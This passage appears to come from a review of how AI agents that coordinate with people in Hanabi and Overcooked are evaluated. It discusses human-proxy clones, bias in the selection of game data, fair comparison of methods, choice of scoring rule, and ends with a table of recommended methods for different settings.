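An entrant trained with methods and data similar to those used for the proxies may share faults with them that people don't have. This could inflate the score of the full-data best response, because its training partner learned from the same games as the proxies. Off-belief learning used no human data, so shared faults of this kind cannot explain its success, which makes its result more convincing.

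All the games come from a community that teaches its conventions. In the games that Fukushima and Puphal analysed, people beat the literal prediction by 24 percentage points in pairs with only one game together and by 27 in pairs with five or more. Most of the shared understanding therefore seems to exist before two players meet. An agent that does well with the proxies could still confuse a casual player who has not learned these conventions.

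The games released to entrants exclude low-scoring games as well as lost ones. No two-player game scored below 13, and people played cards without a hint about a third as often as in a less selective sample from the same site. Anyone who builds their own proxy from these games will miss much of what people do in difficult positions.

The clone that Fukushima and Puphal trained on 1,700 of them is an example. When it played a card after a colour hint about another card, it failed slightly more often than the literal prediction, whereas people succeeded 61 percentage points more often than predicted. An agent that used the finesse well would lose points with this clone but gain them with experienced people. The challenge's own proxies learned from far more data and may have kept more of the rare conventions, but the researchers did not measure those proxies.

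An agent can score well on average without sharing all its partner's conventions. Fukushima and Puphal stopped level-5 agents from making the type of play that contributed most to their margin over the literal prediction. The agents lost only 0.39 points, and they would have lost most of that if the same number of plays had been blocked at random. Blocking eight types together lowered the score by 1.84 points, whereas the losses from blocking each type separately added up to 0.77. The agents could work around one missing convention, often by playing the card a turn later, but not several at once.

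### When people replace the proxy

Many Overcooked studies still use clones as stand-ins for people. In two 2026 studies that tested agents with both, the same method ranked first with clones and with people. Kang and colleagues' state-blocking agent led in all five kitchens with 40 participants. Zhang and colleagues' agent led with 73 participants in the two kitchens used for the human trial, although it had never trained in either. Participants also rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating.

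Clones can therefore identify a method with a clear advantage in Overcooked, but these studies are weaker evidence that clones can rank methods that perform similarly. Each team was testing its own method, and neither study included the other team's method. People can also narrow the gap between methods by working around an agent's habits, as they did in the trial by Carroll and colleagues.

Hanabi gives more reason for caution, because the ranking can depend on the partner's skill. In the trial by Hu and colleagues, human experts were the best partners for other experts but worse than both artificial agents for beginners. Testing with a proxy that plays like an expert would not have revealed the result for beginners.

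The ranking can also depend on what researchers measure, as with the three artificial partners that Fukushima and colleagues compared, called Full, Intentional and Outer. The games come from a 2017 study of 228 people, in which the partner for each game was assigned at random. Full and Intentional took the person's likely response into account when choosing hints, and Outer did not.

| Partner | People's plays that failed | Agent's own plays |
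|---|---|---|
| Full | 14.4% | Failed 15.4% of the time |
| Intentional | 17.6% | Almost never failed |
| Outer | 34.4% | Almost never failed |

People made the fewest failed plays with the Full agent, so a test of how well people understand an agent's hints would favour it. But the Intentional agent had the highest average score. Full also treated the hints it received as signals to play or discard, and so took more risks.

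Scores can also fail to reflect what people think of a partner. Fukushima and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people preferred rule-based Hanabi agents to ones trained by reinforcement learning, despite similar scores. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires to measure these opinions. In one of its studies, 94 people each played two rounds with another person and two with each of two artificial agents, so the researchers could compare each person's opinions of all three partners.

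### Making the comparison fair

Every method should get the same data, a comparable network and the same tuning effort. Kang and colleagues tuned their own method separately for each environment but ran the competing methods from their official implementations. This is common practice, but it favours the new method. Most methods also trained for 30 million steps, while the one that trained across many kitchens had 3 billion.

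Researchers should fix the scoring rule before they see any results. In the games that Fukushima and colleagues analysed, people with artificial partners averaged 7.2 when a lost game scored zero and 12.1 when it kept the points already earned. Pairs of artificial agents averaged 10.7 and 11.7 under the same two rules. The agent pairs were clearly ahead when lost games scored zero, but the two groups were about level when lost games kept their points.

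An average over partners can hide complete failure with one of them. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to describe different Overcooked players and turn the descriptions into programs that served as training partners. It then tested agents with four new scripted partners. The fictitious co-play agents never put an onion in a pot, and their average score with their worst partner was zero. The agents trained with the language model's partners averaged 31 with their worst partner. The standard deviation between training runs was 45, so even this method did not always produce a reliable partner.

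The same variation makes it unwise to judge a method by one trained agent. Wolski and colleagues trained eight agents for each version of other-play, and in one version three of the eight were noticeably weak. If every agent plays with every other, a few weak ones affect a large share of the pairings. The researchers therefore used each agent only once per comparison when they calculated margins of error.

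In human trials, a few frequent players can dominate the results. Two people supplied 53 per cent of the human plays in the 2017 data. When every play counts equally, people beat the literal prediction by 4 percentage points more with Full than with Intentional, but this difference disappears when each person is weighted equally instead.

### Which method to try first

No trial has compared all these methods by pairing them with people, so the table is a starting point, and each first choice should have to outperform the alternative in the last column. The advice for partners of mixed skill has the weakest support, because the trial with 56 strangers found no clear benefit from modelling several skill levels.

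| Human data | Simulator | Partners | Conventions | Try first | Compare with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fast and accurate | Mixed skill | Mostly set by the task, as in a kitchen | A diverse population, plus many environments if the setting will change | Fictitious co-play |
| None, or a few thousand games | Fast, with exact rules | Skilled | Mostly follow from giving useful signals | Off-belief learning | Best response to a clone |
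| A few thousand games | Fast and accurate | Skilled | Arbitrary and taught | Both regularised reinforcement learning and a best response, since neither wins consistently | A language model with the conventions in its prompt |
| Enough to show the common conventions: half an hour for ordinary driving, perhaps 100,000 games for Hanabi | Fast and accurate | Similar to the people in the data | Arbitrary | Regularised reinforcement learning | Best response to the same clone |
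| As above | Fast and accurate | Beginners to experts | Arbitrary | Training with simulated partners of several skill levels | Best response to a single clone |
| As above | Slow or inaccurate | Similar to the people in the data | Arbitrary | A clone, with search if the rules allow it to look ahead | Regularised reinforcement learning with a strong penalty |
| Any amount | Fast and accurate | The same partner for many rounds | Several in use | An agent with a memory that adapts | The same agent with its memory cleared each round |
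| None | Fast and accurate | Agents that other teams trained by the same method | Arbitrary choices between interchangeable labels | Other-play | Off-belief learning |
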